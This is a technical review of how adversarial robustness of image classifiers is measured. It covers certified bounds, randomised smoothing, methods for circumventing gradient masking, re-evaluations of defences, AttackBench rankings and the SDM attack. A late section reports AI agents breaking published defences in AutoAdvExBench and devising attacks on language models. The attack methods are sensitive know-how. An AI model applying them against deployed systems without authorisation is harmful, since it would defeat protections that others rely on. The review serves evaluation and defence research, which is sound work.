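Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, and an attack changes its answer on 35 of those 90. Robust accuracy is then at most 55%, because the attack has produced 35 adversarial examples that anyone can check. The attack found no error near the other 55 images, either because none exists or because the search was too weak. An attack therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, which a stronger attack may lower.

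A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method can. If a program proves that no perturbation within the budget can change the classifier's answer on 40 of the 100 images, robust accuracy is at least 40%. The true figure is then between 40% and 55%, because the 15 images that withstood the attack but have no proof are undecided.

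### Proofs and their looseness

To prove that a network is robust at an image, a verification program must show that the correct class's logit stays above every other logit throughout the permitted region. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, explain that exact programs can take exponentially long, so many programs instead compute a guaranteed lower bound on the gap between the correct logit and the others. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes lower and upper bounds on each unit's value, one layer at a time.

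The interval method can underestimate the gap between the correct logit and its rival so much that it fails to certify a robust image. Suppose an attacker can change two pixel values by a and b, each at most 0.1 in size. Two units in the network compute u = a + b and v = a − b, and the gap is 0.3 + u + v. The interval method bounds u and v separately. Each can fall to −0.2, so the method's lower bound on the gap is −0.1 and it cannot certify the image. But u + v = 2a, so the real gap never falls below 0.1. A failed proof therefore doesn't settle whether an adversarial example exists, and neither does a failed attack.

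Certified training can make a classifier's robustness easier to prove by minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but it often reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Adversarial training minimises the loss that PGD finds, which is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, analysed a certification method that works with any network. It turns a classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image and returns the class that f is most likely to give. Suppose f gives the leading class with probability at least p_A, and any other class with probability at most p_B. Then g's answer stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 norm below

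R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, because a standard normal variable is below 1.28 in 90% of draws. In practice, Cohen and colleagues set p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

If σ is 0.25 and f classifies 90% of noisy copies as "cat", the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. At 99%, it is 0.58.

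The proof is based on the worst case, which is the classifier f whose share of "cat" answers falls most under a perturbation δ, among all those with the same p_A. Adding δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the worst f has a flat boundary at right angles to that shift. Its share of "cat" answers falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, a perturbation of length 0.2 lowers the share from 90% to about 68%, and one of length 0.32 lowers it to 50%. Cohen and colleagues also proved that p_A and p_B alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

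Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it. It guesses the leading class from 100 noisy copies of the image, then uses another 100,000 to find a value that p_A almost certainly exceeds. The chance of a wrong certificate is at most 0.1%. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ, or 0.95 when σ is 0.25. More noise allows a larger radius but makes images harder to classify. On ImageNet, the best network at a radius of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49% and an ordinary accuracy of 67%. For the best network at a radius of 3, the figures were 12% and 44%.

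The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier g under the L2 norm, but not f on its own. It is also narrow compared with L∞ budgets. In a 224 by 224 photograph, changing every value by a third of a brightness level already gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.5. The usual L∞ budget for ImageNet allows each value to change by four levels.

### The distance between proofs and attacks

On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the method from Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma reaches a certified accuracy of 35.84% with ReLU networks, the most common kind. The highest AutoAttack accuracy on RobustBench is 75.28%, but a stronger attack lowered that network's accuracy to 73.10%, so the highest remaining figure is 73.71%, from another network. The 38-point gap between that figure and the certified one overstates how far proofs lag behind, because other network designs reach higher certified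 accuracy. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based networks, which limit how fast the output can change, as the undisputed leaders at this budget.

Under the L2 norm, *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 54.4% at a budget of 0.5 for a 2019 smoothing method, and a higher figure for its own. The 20 RobustBench networks that Bunzel examined at this budget average 76.36% accuracy under AutoAttack.

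These comparisons pair the accuracy proven for one network with the accuracy of a different network under attack, so they don't give both a lower and an upper bound on the robust accuracy of either. Adversarially trained networks usually score well under attack but are hard to verify. For most of them, the only evidence of robustness is that attacks have failed, and the strength of that evidence depends on why the attacks failed.

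### Three kinds of useless gradient

Attacks often fail because of gradient masking, which hides a network's adversarial examples without removing them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner use the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where a defence's design necessarily causes gradient masking. They distinguish three kinds and give a different way to attack each.

**Shattered gradients** are gradients that are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step with no useful slope. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth, and the attacker's margin is m = 3r − 1.6, where r is the rounded value. A pixel at 0.52 rounds to 0.5, so m is −0.1 and the attack has not yet succeeded. A tiny change to the pixel leaves r at 0.5, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't change the pixel.

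The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker keeps the rounding when computing the network's output, but treats r as equal to the pixel value when computing the gradient, so the slope is 3. Two steps of 0.02 raise the pixel to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6, and m becomes 0.2. The forward pass must keep the rounding because without it the attacker would compute m = 0.02 at 0.54 and stop, although the real classifier would still receive 0.5 and classify the image correctly.

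**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that randomise the network or its input. If the average slope for a pixel is 1 and random variation has a standard deviation of 5, a single gradient has the right sign only 58% of the time. An attacker can correct for this by averaging many gradients, as in expectation over transformation. Averaging 100 gradients reduces the standard deviation to 0.5, and the sign is then right 98% of the time.

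**Vanishing or exploding gradients** typically occur when a defence runs a long loop before classifying the image. If each of 50 rounds halves the gradient, it shrinks by a factor of about 10^15, and if each round doubles it, it grows by the same factor. The attacker can avoid the loop by writing the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images the loop would leave unchanged. For example, if the loop replaces each image with the nearest one that a generative model can produce, the attacker searches among the generator's outputs. When the gradient vanishes in the softmax instead, as in defensive distillation, the attacker can restore it by rescaling the logits or using a margin loss.

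### Nine defences, then thirteen

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested these remedies on all nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference whose papers argued for white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly, while staying within the limits that each paper had set. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the six and to 5% and 9% for the other two. These figures exclude the adversarial training that some of the six added. The partly broken defence kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training.

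After 2018, researchers increasingly designed adaptive attacks against their own defences, but these attacks were often incomplete. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences that had been tested this way, all from three leading conferences. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each one needs careful tuning to its defence.

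### Warning signs

Some results cannot occur if a white-box attack is working properly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five:

- **A one-step attack beats an iterative one.** The iterative attack has probably got stuck.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** Extra access should never make an attack weaker.
- **An unlimited budget does not reduce accuracy to 0%.** With no limit, an attacker can replace the image with a picture of something else.
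- **Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack misses.** The test draws 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
- **A larger budget does not cause more errors.** A larger budget permits every perturbation that the smaller one did, and a significant increase should cause significantly more errors.

The number of steps also needs checking. If accuracy is still falling when the run ends, the attack needs more steps and the reported accuracy is too high. If extra steps make no difference, the attack may have found nearly all the adversarial examples it can, or it may be stuck. The five signs can help tell these cases apart.

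The absence of warning signs does not prove that an attack is adequate. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner cautioned that their list of five signs might not cover every case of gradient masking, but some researchers began to treat it as a test that a defence could pass. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that the signs miss some cases, so a clean result is not conclusive. They were mainly concerned with defences that add random noise to the network.

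### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, reports high robustness for a defence that doesn't use adversarial training. The defence makes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, feeds them to one network, and takes a separate set of class scores from each of several layers. A rule called CrossMax combines the scores. It subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, and takes the third-highest resulting score for each class.

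The paper tested the defence with AutoAttack and reported robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. When an attack started from a blank image and aimed for "cat", the result had catlike features. This was a second reason for optimism about the defence, since many robust networks behave this way.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its published code and found evidence that the original tests were too weak. When they plotted the loss around an image, the surface was full of spikes. The spikes mostly disappeared once they held the random choices constant, but a significant local minimum remained.

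Their second check tested the attack itself. They retrained the network's last layer so that every image definitely had an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack on this altered network. A sound attack should have succeeded every time, but this one succeeded in only 60% of the tests.

They then built a stronger attack in stages. The main change was to replace CrossMax with a plain average, compute the perturbation on this altered copy, and transfer it to the real defence. CrossMax uses one layer's score for each class and can switch layers as the image changes, whereas an average lets every layer contribute to the gradient. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 100 test images with a budget of 8/255:

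| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| + transfer from the copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| + averaged gradients | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| + margin loss and other tuning | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of this and an adapted Auto-PGD | 10.9 | 13.6 |

A sample of 100 images gives a standard error of about three percentage points for the lowest figures, far too little to explain a fall of 50 points. Plain PGD already beat AutoAttack, probably because its extra steps helped it cope with the defence's noise. Attacks transferred from the altered copy then beat the direct attack, a result close to the second warning sign. The catlike features were real but didn't show that the defence was robust.

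The first version of this re-evaluation was also wrong. Fort found that it ran several attacks in a row and measured each perturbation from the previous attack's output instead of from the original image, so the total perturbation could be ten times the budget. An attack gives a valid upper bound on robustness only if its images stay within the budget, so Zhang and colleagues recommend saving them to disk and checking them with a separate program. They used no new techniques, and argue that breaking a defence now mainly requires applying known methods thoroughly.

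### Does reinforcement learning make classifiers robust?

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by trial and reward. The network guesses a class and gets a reward of 1 if the guess is right. Half of the time the guess is completely random, and otherwise it is drawn from the network's own probabilities. The researchers attacked the classifiers with PGD, AutoAttack and adversarial examples transferred between networks trained in different ways.

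The main result is for a six-layer network on CIFAR-10. Under 250 steps of PGD with an L2 budget of 7.0, the network had 55.77% accuracy when trained with reinforcement learning and 5.00% when trained ordinarily. Without an attack, the accuracies were 88.50% and 90.74%, respectively.

That budget is fourteen times the usual one. It allows every pixel value to change by 32 brightness levels, and changes of 25 levels have reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, so 56% accuracy at this budget is a reason to suspect a problem with the attack.

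The paper's results under the L∞ norm confirm the suspicion. An L∞ perturbation of at most 16/255 has an L2 norm of at most 3.48 on CIFAR-10, so an attacker with an L2 budget of 3.5 may use it too. Each row below pairs an L∞ budget with a slightly larger L2 budget that contains it, for the network trained by reinforcement learning:

| L∞ budget | Accuracy under L∞ PGD | L2 budget that contains it | Accuracy under L2 PGD |
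|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 71.88% | 0.5 | 71.17% |
| 4/255 | 49.28% | 1.0 | 70.11% |
| 8/255 | 15.76% | 2.0 | 69.05% |
| 16/255 | 4.18% | 3.5 | 65.52% |

Robust accuracy is therefore at most 4.18% at an L2 budget of 3.5, and it can't be higher than that at 7.0. The L2 attack gave a figure of 65.52% at 3.5 because it missed most of the adversarial examples.

Other results also suggest gradient masking. Quadrupling the L2 budget from 0.5 to 2.0 lowered accuracy by only two points. Perturbations computed on the ordinary network reduced the reinforcement-trained network's accuracy to 8.29%, far below the 55.77% under direct attack. During PGD, successive gradients often pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of about −0.2, compared with 0.8 for the ordinary network. Zou and colleagues say the defence works through these unstable gradients, but such gradients also fit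 the definition of gradient masking.

Under AutoAttack, the reinforcement-trained network lost nearly all of its advantage, keeping 11.96% accuracy compared with 11.6% for the ordinary network. The paper gives AutoAttack's budget as 7.0 without naming the norm, so these figures may not be comparable with the PGD results at an L2 budget of 7.0. Zou and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning alone makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them.

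They make a stronger claim for reinforcement learning combined with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, this combination kept 32.41% accuracy after all four AutoAttack components, compared with 19.55% for adversarial training alone. The gain was much smaller on CIFAR-100 (15.14% against 13.95%) and on a 100-class version of ImageNet (8.94% against 8.08%). On these two datasets, the combination was also 7 and 12 points less accurate on unaltered images, respectively.

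The experiments don't rule out gradient masking in the combined network either. Direct PGD with an L2 budget of 7.0 left it with 46.91% accuracy, but perturbations made on the network with adversarial training alone lowered its accuracy to 22.56%. Square Attack also lowered accuracy by another three points after AutoAttack's gradient attacks, well above the 0.2 that triggers AutoAttack's warning. The other three networks, including the undefended one, also exceeded that threshold, so the large drop is not specific to reinforcement learning. Zou and colleagues did not design an attack for their defence, and say that one might expose further weaknesses. An obvious candidate would start from a transferred perturbation and continue with Auto-PGD and a margin loss on the defended network.

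### AI agents as attackers

An AI agent might be able to break defences if doing so mostly means applying known methods with care. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 75 implementations of image defences, 51 from research papers and 24 from a self-study course that rewrites published defences as short, clear exercises. The agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return perturbed versions within the usual L∞ budget. It succeeds if accuracy falls below half its original value.

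General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that works in four stages. With the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it completed them for this many of the 51 research defences:

| Stage | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defended classifier correctly | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Attack it with FGSM | 13 |
| Attack it with PGD | 11 |

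Most failures happened before any attack began. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't have. In the later stages, the main obstacle was gradient masking. The agent never found the right repair when a gradient existed but gave no useful direction. Attacks were cheap, costing $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

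The final version of the benchmark, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), reports higher scores. A combination of agents broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the defences and 79% of the exercises, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13% and 75%. Success on the exercises was therefore a poor predictor of success on research code.

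Even a perfect attacker might not score 100%, because some defences may be robust. For example, AutoAttack leaves the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues with 44.04% accuracy, so it would just miss the benchmark's threshold of 43.65%, which is half the network's original accuracy.

These scores weaken the claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, at least for agents that read the code and adjust their method. They come from models more than a year behind the current ones, so today's agents can probably do better. In work on language models, AI agents in *Claudini* (2026) devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and the paper proposes this kind of automated search as a minimum test for new defences.

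## How the attacks compare in strength, cost and assumptions

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports the accuracy of one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network under several attacks. The network labels 87.57% of unaltered images correctly. FGSM lowers its accuracy to 60.12%, PGD with 20 steps to 51.58%, PGD with 100 steps to 49.83% and AutoAttack to 48.18%. A Carlini-Wagner attack confined to an L∞ budget lowers it to 51.60%, but this attack ran for only 30 steps, so comparing it with 100-step PGD doesn't show which method is better.

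### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair comparison requires running every attack on the same networks and images, under the same norm and with the same amount of computation. The same number of iterations can require different amounts of computation, because one iteration may take a single forward and backward pass or several. Restarts and searches for a constant such as c multiply the computation further. Carlini and Wagner allowed their L2 attack up to 200,000 gradient computations per image and target, whereas Dong ran it for 100 iterations to plot accuracy against the perturbation budget.

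Comparing the attacks also requires a common measure of success. Papers on fixed-budget attacks usually report a success rate at one ε, while papers on minimum-norm attacks report a mean or median perturbation size, and neither figure can be converted into the other.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark *AttackBench* to remove these differences. The 2025 version covers about twenty gradient-based attacks in 102 implementations from six public libraries and the attacks' original code. Cinà and colleagues count 815 experiments, but their breakdown (510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet) adds up to 650.

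They used five CIFAR-10 networks: an undefended one, one trained for provable robustness, two adversarially trained ones, and the network from Xiao and colleagues, whose gradients mislead attackers. On ImageNet, they used one undefended network and three adversarially trained ones.

Each attack may make 2,000 passes per image, counting forward and backward passes separately, which is enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. A wrapper around the network counts the passes and, once the attack reaches the limit, returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack keeps running but gets no new information. The wrapper also records the smallest successful perturbation from the whole run, because some attacks return only the last one they tried.

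Fixed-budget attacks need an extra search over ε to find the smallest perturbation. The benchmark runs them at up to ten values of ε, starting at 1/255 for the L∞ norm. It doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has upper and lower limits, then narrows the gap by binary search. Each run gets about a tenth of the 2,000 passes.

### The optimality score

For each image, the benchmark takes the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found. Together, these results represent an imaginary best attack, and each real attack's score measures how close it comes to this one:

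score = (ρ·ε₀ − A) / (ρ·ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the network's accuracy on unaltered images, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the best attack reduces accuracy to zero. A is the area under the curve of accuracy against budget, from 0 to ε₀, for the attack being scored, and A* is the same area for the best attack. An attack scores 1 if it matches the best result on every image and 0 if it finds no adversarial example within ε₀.

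Suppose a network classifies four images correctly, and the smallest perturbations that any attack found for them have sizes of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Then ρ is 1, ε₀ is 0.8 and A* is the mean size, 0.5. One attack needed sizes of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. The last exceeds ε₀, so it counts as 0.8. A is therefore 0.55, and the score is 0.25/0.30, or 83%.

The score depends heavily on the most robust image. If every attack also finds a perturbation of size 2 for a fifth image, ε₀ rises to 2 and the same attack scores 93%, although it did no better on the other four. For one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the L∞ curve extends to a budget of about 0.25, eight times the usual 8/255. Most of an attack's score on that network therefore comes from budgets evaluators seldom use, and a two-point lead in score does not imply a two-point difference in robust accuracy at 8/255.

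The scores also depend on which attacks are in the benchmark, so adding one that finds smaller perturbations lowers the scores of all the others.

### The ranking

These are the highest scores on CIFAR-10, averaged over the five networks and expressed as percentages:

| Norm | Attack | Score |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | Auto-PGD, targeted | 97.6 |
| L∞ | Auto-PGD | 97.5 |
| L∞ | Basic iterative method | 94.6 |
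| L∞ | PGD | 93.2 |
| L2 | DDN | 92.9 |
| L2 | Auto-PGD | 92.9 |
| L2 | Auto-PGD, targeted | 92.2 |
| L0 | σ-zero | 98.4 |
| L0 | FMN | 85.3 |

Auto-PGD did well despite being designed for a fixed budget. On ImageNet, targeted Auto-PGD (99.2), DDN (98.6) and σ-zero (99.8) again scored highest under these three norms. FGSM scored only 62.9 on CIFAR-10 under L∞, but it used about 60 passes per image instead of up to 2,000.

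Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all of the strongest attacks rescale the gradient or otherwise separate its size from the step length, and that none of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size. The attacks also differ in other ways, so the ranking alone does not prove that these two features caused the high scores.

The averages hide large differences between networks. DDN and Auto-PGD tied on average under L2, but DDN did better on the network trained for provable robustness (88.7 against 81.1) and Auto-PGD did better on the one from Xiao and colleagues (92.8 against 83.2). FAB is not among the L∞ leaders because it scored below 1 on the network from Xiao and colleagues, where it had also failed as part of AutoAttack. It scored between 96 and 99 on the other four.

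The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack is not among the five best or the five worst, and its scores appear only in the appendix, listed separately for each network. Averaged across the networks, the best of its five implementations scored 81.8 and the worst 64.8. The best scored 96.0 on the undefended network and 94.4 on one of the adversarially trained networks, but only 58.2 on the network trained for provable robustness.

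The limit on passes probably weakened the Carlini-Wagner attack's results. Cinà and colleagues shortened its usual search for c to fit into 2,000 passes. The attack had earlier done slightly better than DDN on MNIST when allowed up to 90,000 steps. The benchmark therefore shows that the attack is inefficient, but not how strong it is when the attacker has plenty of time.

The benchmark measured untargeted success for every attack, so any wrong label counted. Even targeted Auto-PGD kept whichever result gave the smallest perturbation. The ranking therefore doesn't show which attack is best at forcing a chosen label, which is what Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to do. It also leaves out attacks that work without gradients.

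### Different programs for the same attack

The library used to run an attack can affect the result more than the choice of attack. Five libraries' versions of PGD averaged between 88.2 and 93.2 on CIFAR-10 under L∞, a wider spread than the gap between the best of those versions and targeted Auto-PGD.

The largest difference was on ImageNet, where Auto-PGD scored 39.1 under L∞ with its original code and 97.0 with the version in the AdvLib library. Under L2, the scores were 36.2 and 95.9. Cinà and colleagues observed that the original code used cross-entropy loss, whereas AdvLib uses DLR by default. However, the two versions averaged 97.5 and 96.2 on CIFAR-10 under L∞, so the loss may not fully explain the difference on ImageNet.

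Default settings caused other gaps. The ART library's version of Auto-PGD makes five random starts instead of one. Under the L1 norm, the extra starts used up the passes before the search could reach small budgets, so it scored about 26, compared with 90.9 for the original code. ART's Carlini-Wagner attack computes the gradients of two logits separately instead of the gradient of their difference, so it needs extra backward passes and completes only about half as many steps.

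Programs that make the same number of passes can also take very different amounts of time. In L2 attacks on one adversarially trained network, the original Auto-PGD took 709 seconds and scored 96.0, while AdvLib's version took 277 seconds and scored 95.7.

Some attack implementations did almost no computation. In the main L∞ test, which processed CIFAR-10 images in batches of 128, the TorchAttacks version of Auto-PGD made one forward pass and no backward passes. Its 5.2% success rate on the undefended network was the share of images that the network misclassified without any attack. When run on one image at a time, it tied for first place with a score of 98.5. An evaluator who used batches of 128 could have concluded that an undefended network was almost perfectly robust.

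The appendix gives that failed run a score of 66, although the formula should give 0. Several other attacks with very low success rates, including ART's Carlini-Wagner attack on one network, also have scores that look too high. The scores of the top-ranked attacks are more trustworthy because those attacks succeeded on nearly every image.

### SDM and the choice of objective

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, present a newer attack, sequential difference maximisation, which changes the objective during the run. Their example of cross-entropy ranking a failed attack above a successful one uses two perturbations of one CIFAR-10 image, both within a budget of 8/255:

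| | Correct class | Strongest rival | Cross-entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First perturbation | 30.25% | 20.24% | 1.196 | Fails |
| Second perturbation | 34.74% | 57.45% | 1.057 | Succeeds |

For each of three adversarially trained networks, Liu and colleagues found between 190 and 202 images on which PGD failed and a Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded. On average, PGD's failed perturbations had higher cross-entropy than the successful Carlini-Wagner ones. SDM failed on only 16 to 20 of these images per network.

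SDM aims to maximise the probability margin, the strongest rival's probability minus the correct class's. Liu and colleagues argue that optimising this directly tends to get stuck, so they split the run into stages, each starting where the previous one ended:

1. The first stage lowers the probability of the correct class.
2. Each later stage raises the margin while pushing down one other probability: the second-highest in stage 2, the third-highest in stage 3, and so on.
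3. After five stages, the cycle may start again.

While the attack is still failing, the loss in stage n is essentially

(P_rival − P_y) / (P_rival − P_(n))

where P_y is the correct class's probability and P_(n) is the n-th highest. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.40, its strongest rival 0.30 and the third class 0.20. In stage 3, the loss is −0.10/0.10 = −1. If 0.05 moves from the third class to the rival, the loss rises to −0.05/0.20 = −0.25. The attacker maximises the loss, so this is an improvement, although cross-entropy would register no change at all because the correct class still has 0.40.

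In stage 2, the second-highest probability belongs to the rival, so the denominator would be zero. Adding a tiny constant prevents this, and the steps then follow the plain probability margin. Xie and colleagues had already found this margin to be an effective objective in fixed-budget attacks.

Liu and colleagues compared SDM with other attacks on ResNet-34 networks that had undergone four kinds of adversarial training. Each attack had 500 steps in total, and the budget was 8/255. These are the percentages of CIFAR-10 images misclassified, averaged over the four networks:

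| Attack | Misclassified |
|---|---|
| PGD | 49.3 |
| Auto-PGD | 50.1 |
| Carlini-Wagner, confined to the budget | 52.5 |
| SDM | 54.3 |

SDM led Auto-PGD by 4.2 percentage points but the Carlini-Wagner attack by only 1.8. Changing the objective, without adding SDM's stages, therefore accounts for much of the gain over Auto-PGD. The lead over Auto-PGD also varied with the defence, from 1.5 points on the network with ordinary adversarial training to about five on each of the other three.

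A good objective can save a lot of computation. On the network with ordinary adversarial training, ten steps of SDM caused errors on 56.87% of images, slightly more than the 56.55% from 500 steps of PGD.

AutoAttack remained slightly stronger than SDM overall. Across eight CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, the share of images misclassified was 0.25 percentage points lower under SDM, which used 15–20% of the computation. Replacing Auto-PGD with SDM inside AutoAttack made the ensemble 0.41 percentage points stronger. On one ImageNet network, AutoAttack caused errors on 70.52% of images and took 112 hours on a single graphics processor, while SDM reached 70.31% in about three hours.

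In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, SDM was stronger than Auto-PGD at smaller budgets, including the usual ones, but Auto-PGD was slightly stronger at L∞ budgets of 16/255 and above and at L2 budgets of 1.5 and above. This contradicts their statement that SDM beat PGD, Auto-PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack at every budget they tried.

The tests also don't show how SDM performs against gradient masking, since the defended networks all relied on adversarial training. SDM computes its loss from probabilities, so very large logits could reduce its gradient to zero, as they did in defensive distillation. Liu and colleagues chose the number of stages and steps by experiment and warn that new architectures may need different settings. SDM is untargeted, like the attacks in AttackBench.

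### Current robust-accuracy records

The highest robust accuracies on RobustBench and in *RobustBench*'s own list of networks are:

| Images | Budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Extra data contributed much to the L∞ record for CIFAR-10. The network's designers trained it with 300 million synthetic images, whereas the original training set has 50,000 photographs. The best entry trained without synthetic images or additional photographs has a robust accuracy of 58.09%.

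On ImageNet, the second-place network scores 59.56%. RobustBench's standard test uses 5,000 ImageNet images, so the top two networks differ by six images.

These records may not be the highest achieved. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under an L∞ AutoAttack test for a billion-parameter network trained on a billion images, but RobustBench does not list that network. In July 2026, Bunzel found that all 98 defended networks in the CIFAR-10 L∞ ranking dated from 2018 to 2024, so the lack of a newer record may partly reflect a lack of new submissions.

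### Which attack for which purpose

In the table below, "full model" means access to the weights and gradients. Costs are per image and come from different experiments, so they indicate only the rough scale.

| Attack | Formulation | Norms | Access | Cost | Best use | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Fixed budget | L∞, L2 | Full model | 1 gradient | Quick first check | Misses errors when the gradient changes within the budget |
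| PGD and the basic iterative method | Fixed budget | L∞, L2 | Full model | 7 to 2,000 gradients | Adversarial training | Sticks or cycles with a poor step size |
| Auto-PGD | Fixed budget | L∞, L2, L1 | Full model | 100 gradients per run | Testing at one ε | Can fail with cross-entropy when logits are large |
| SDM | Fixed budget | L∞, L2 | Full model | 10 to 1,000 gradients | Testing with little computation | Slightly behind Auto-PGD at large budgets |
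| Carlini-Wagner | Penalty | L2, L∞, L0 | Full model | Up to 200,000 gradients per target | Small changes towards a chosen class | Inefficient, because it has to search for c |
| DDN and FMN | Minimum norm | DDN: L2; FMN: L0, L1, L2, L∞ | Full model | About 1,000 gradients | Measuring accuracy at every ε | Larger perturbations than necessary when gradients mislead |
| σ-zero | Minimum norm | L0 | Full model | About 1,000 gradients | Changing as few values as possible | No clear failure in AttackBench |
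| FAB | Minimum norm | L∞, L2, L1 | Full model | 900 gradients for nine targets | Second opinion in an ensemble | Finds almost nothing on the network from Xiao and colleagues |
| AutoAttack | Fixed-budget ensemble | L∞, L2, L1 | Full model | Up to 9,727 passes | Minimum test for a new defence | Overrates some randomised defences and some with dummy classes |
| Square Attack | Fixed budget | L∞, L2 | Scores | 5,000 to 10,000 queries | Revealing gradient masking | Usually weaker than gradient attacks |
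| NES and ZOO | NES: fixed budget; ZOO: penalty | NES: L∞; ZOO: L2 | Scores | Thousands to millions of queries | Reaching a chosen class without gradients | NES is unstable where outputs are not smooth |
| Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump | Minimum norm | Mainly L2 | Labels | Usually more queries than with scores | Systems that return only a label | Each query reveals very little |
| Transfer attacks | Usually fixed budget | Mainly L∞ | Surrogate model | No queries during the search | Systems that are hard to query | Seldom reach a chosen class on defended networks |
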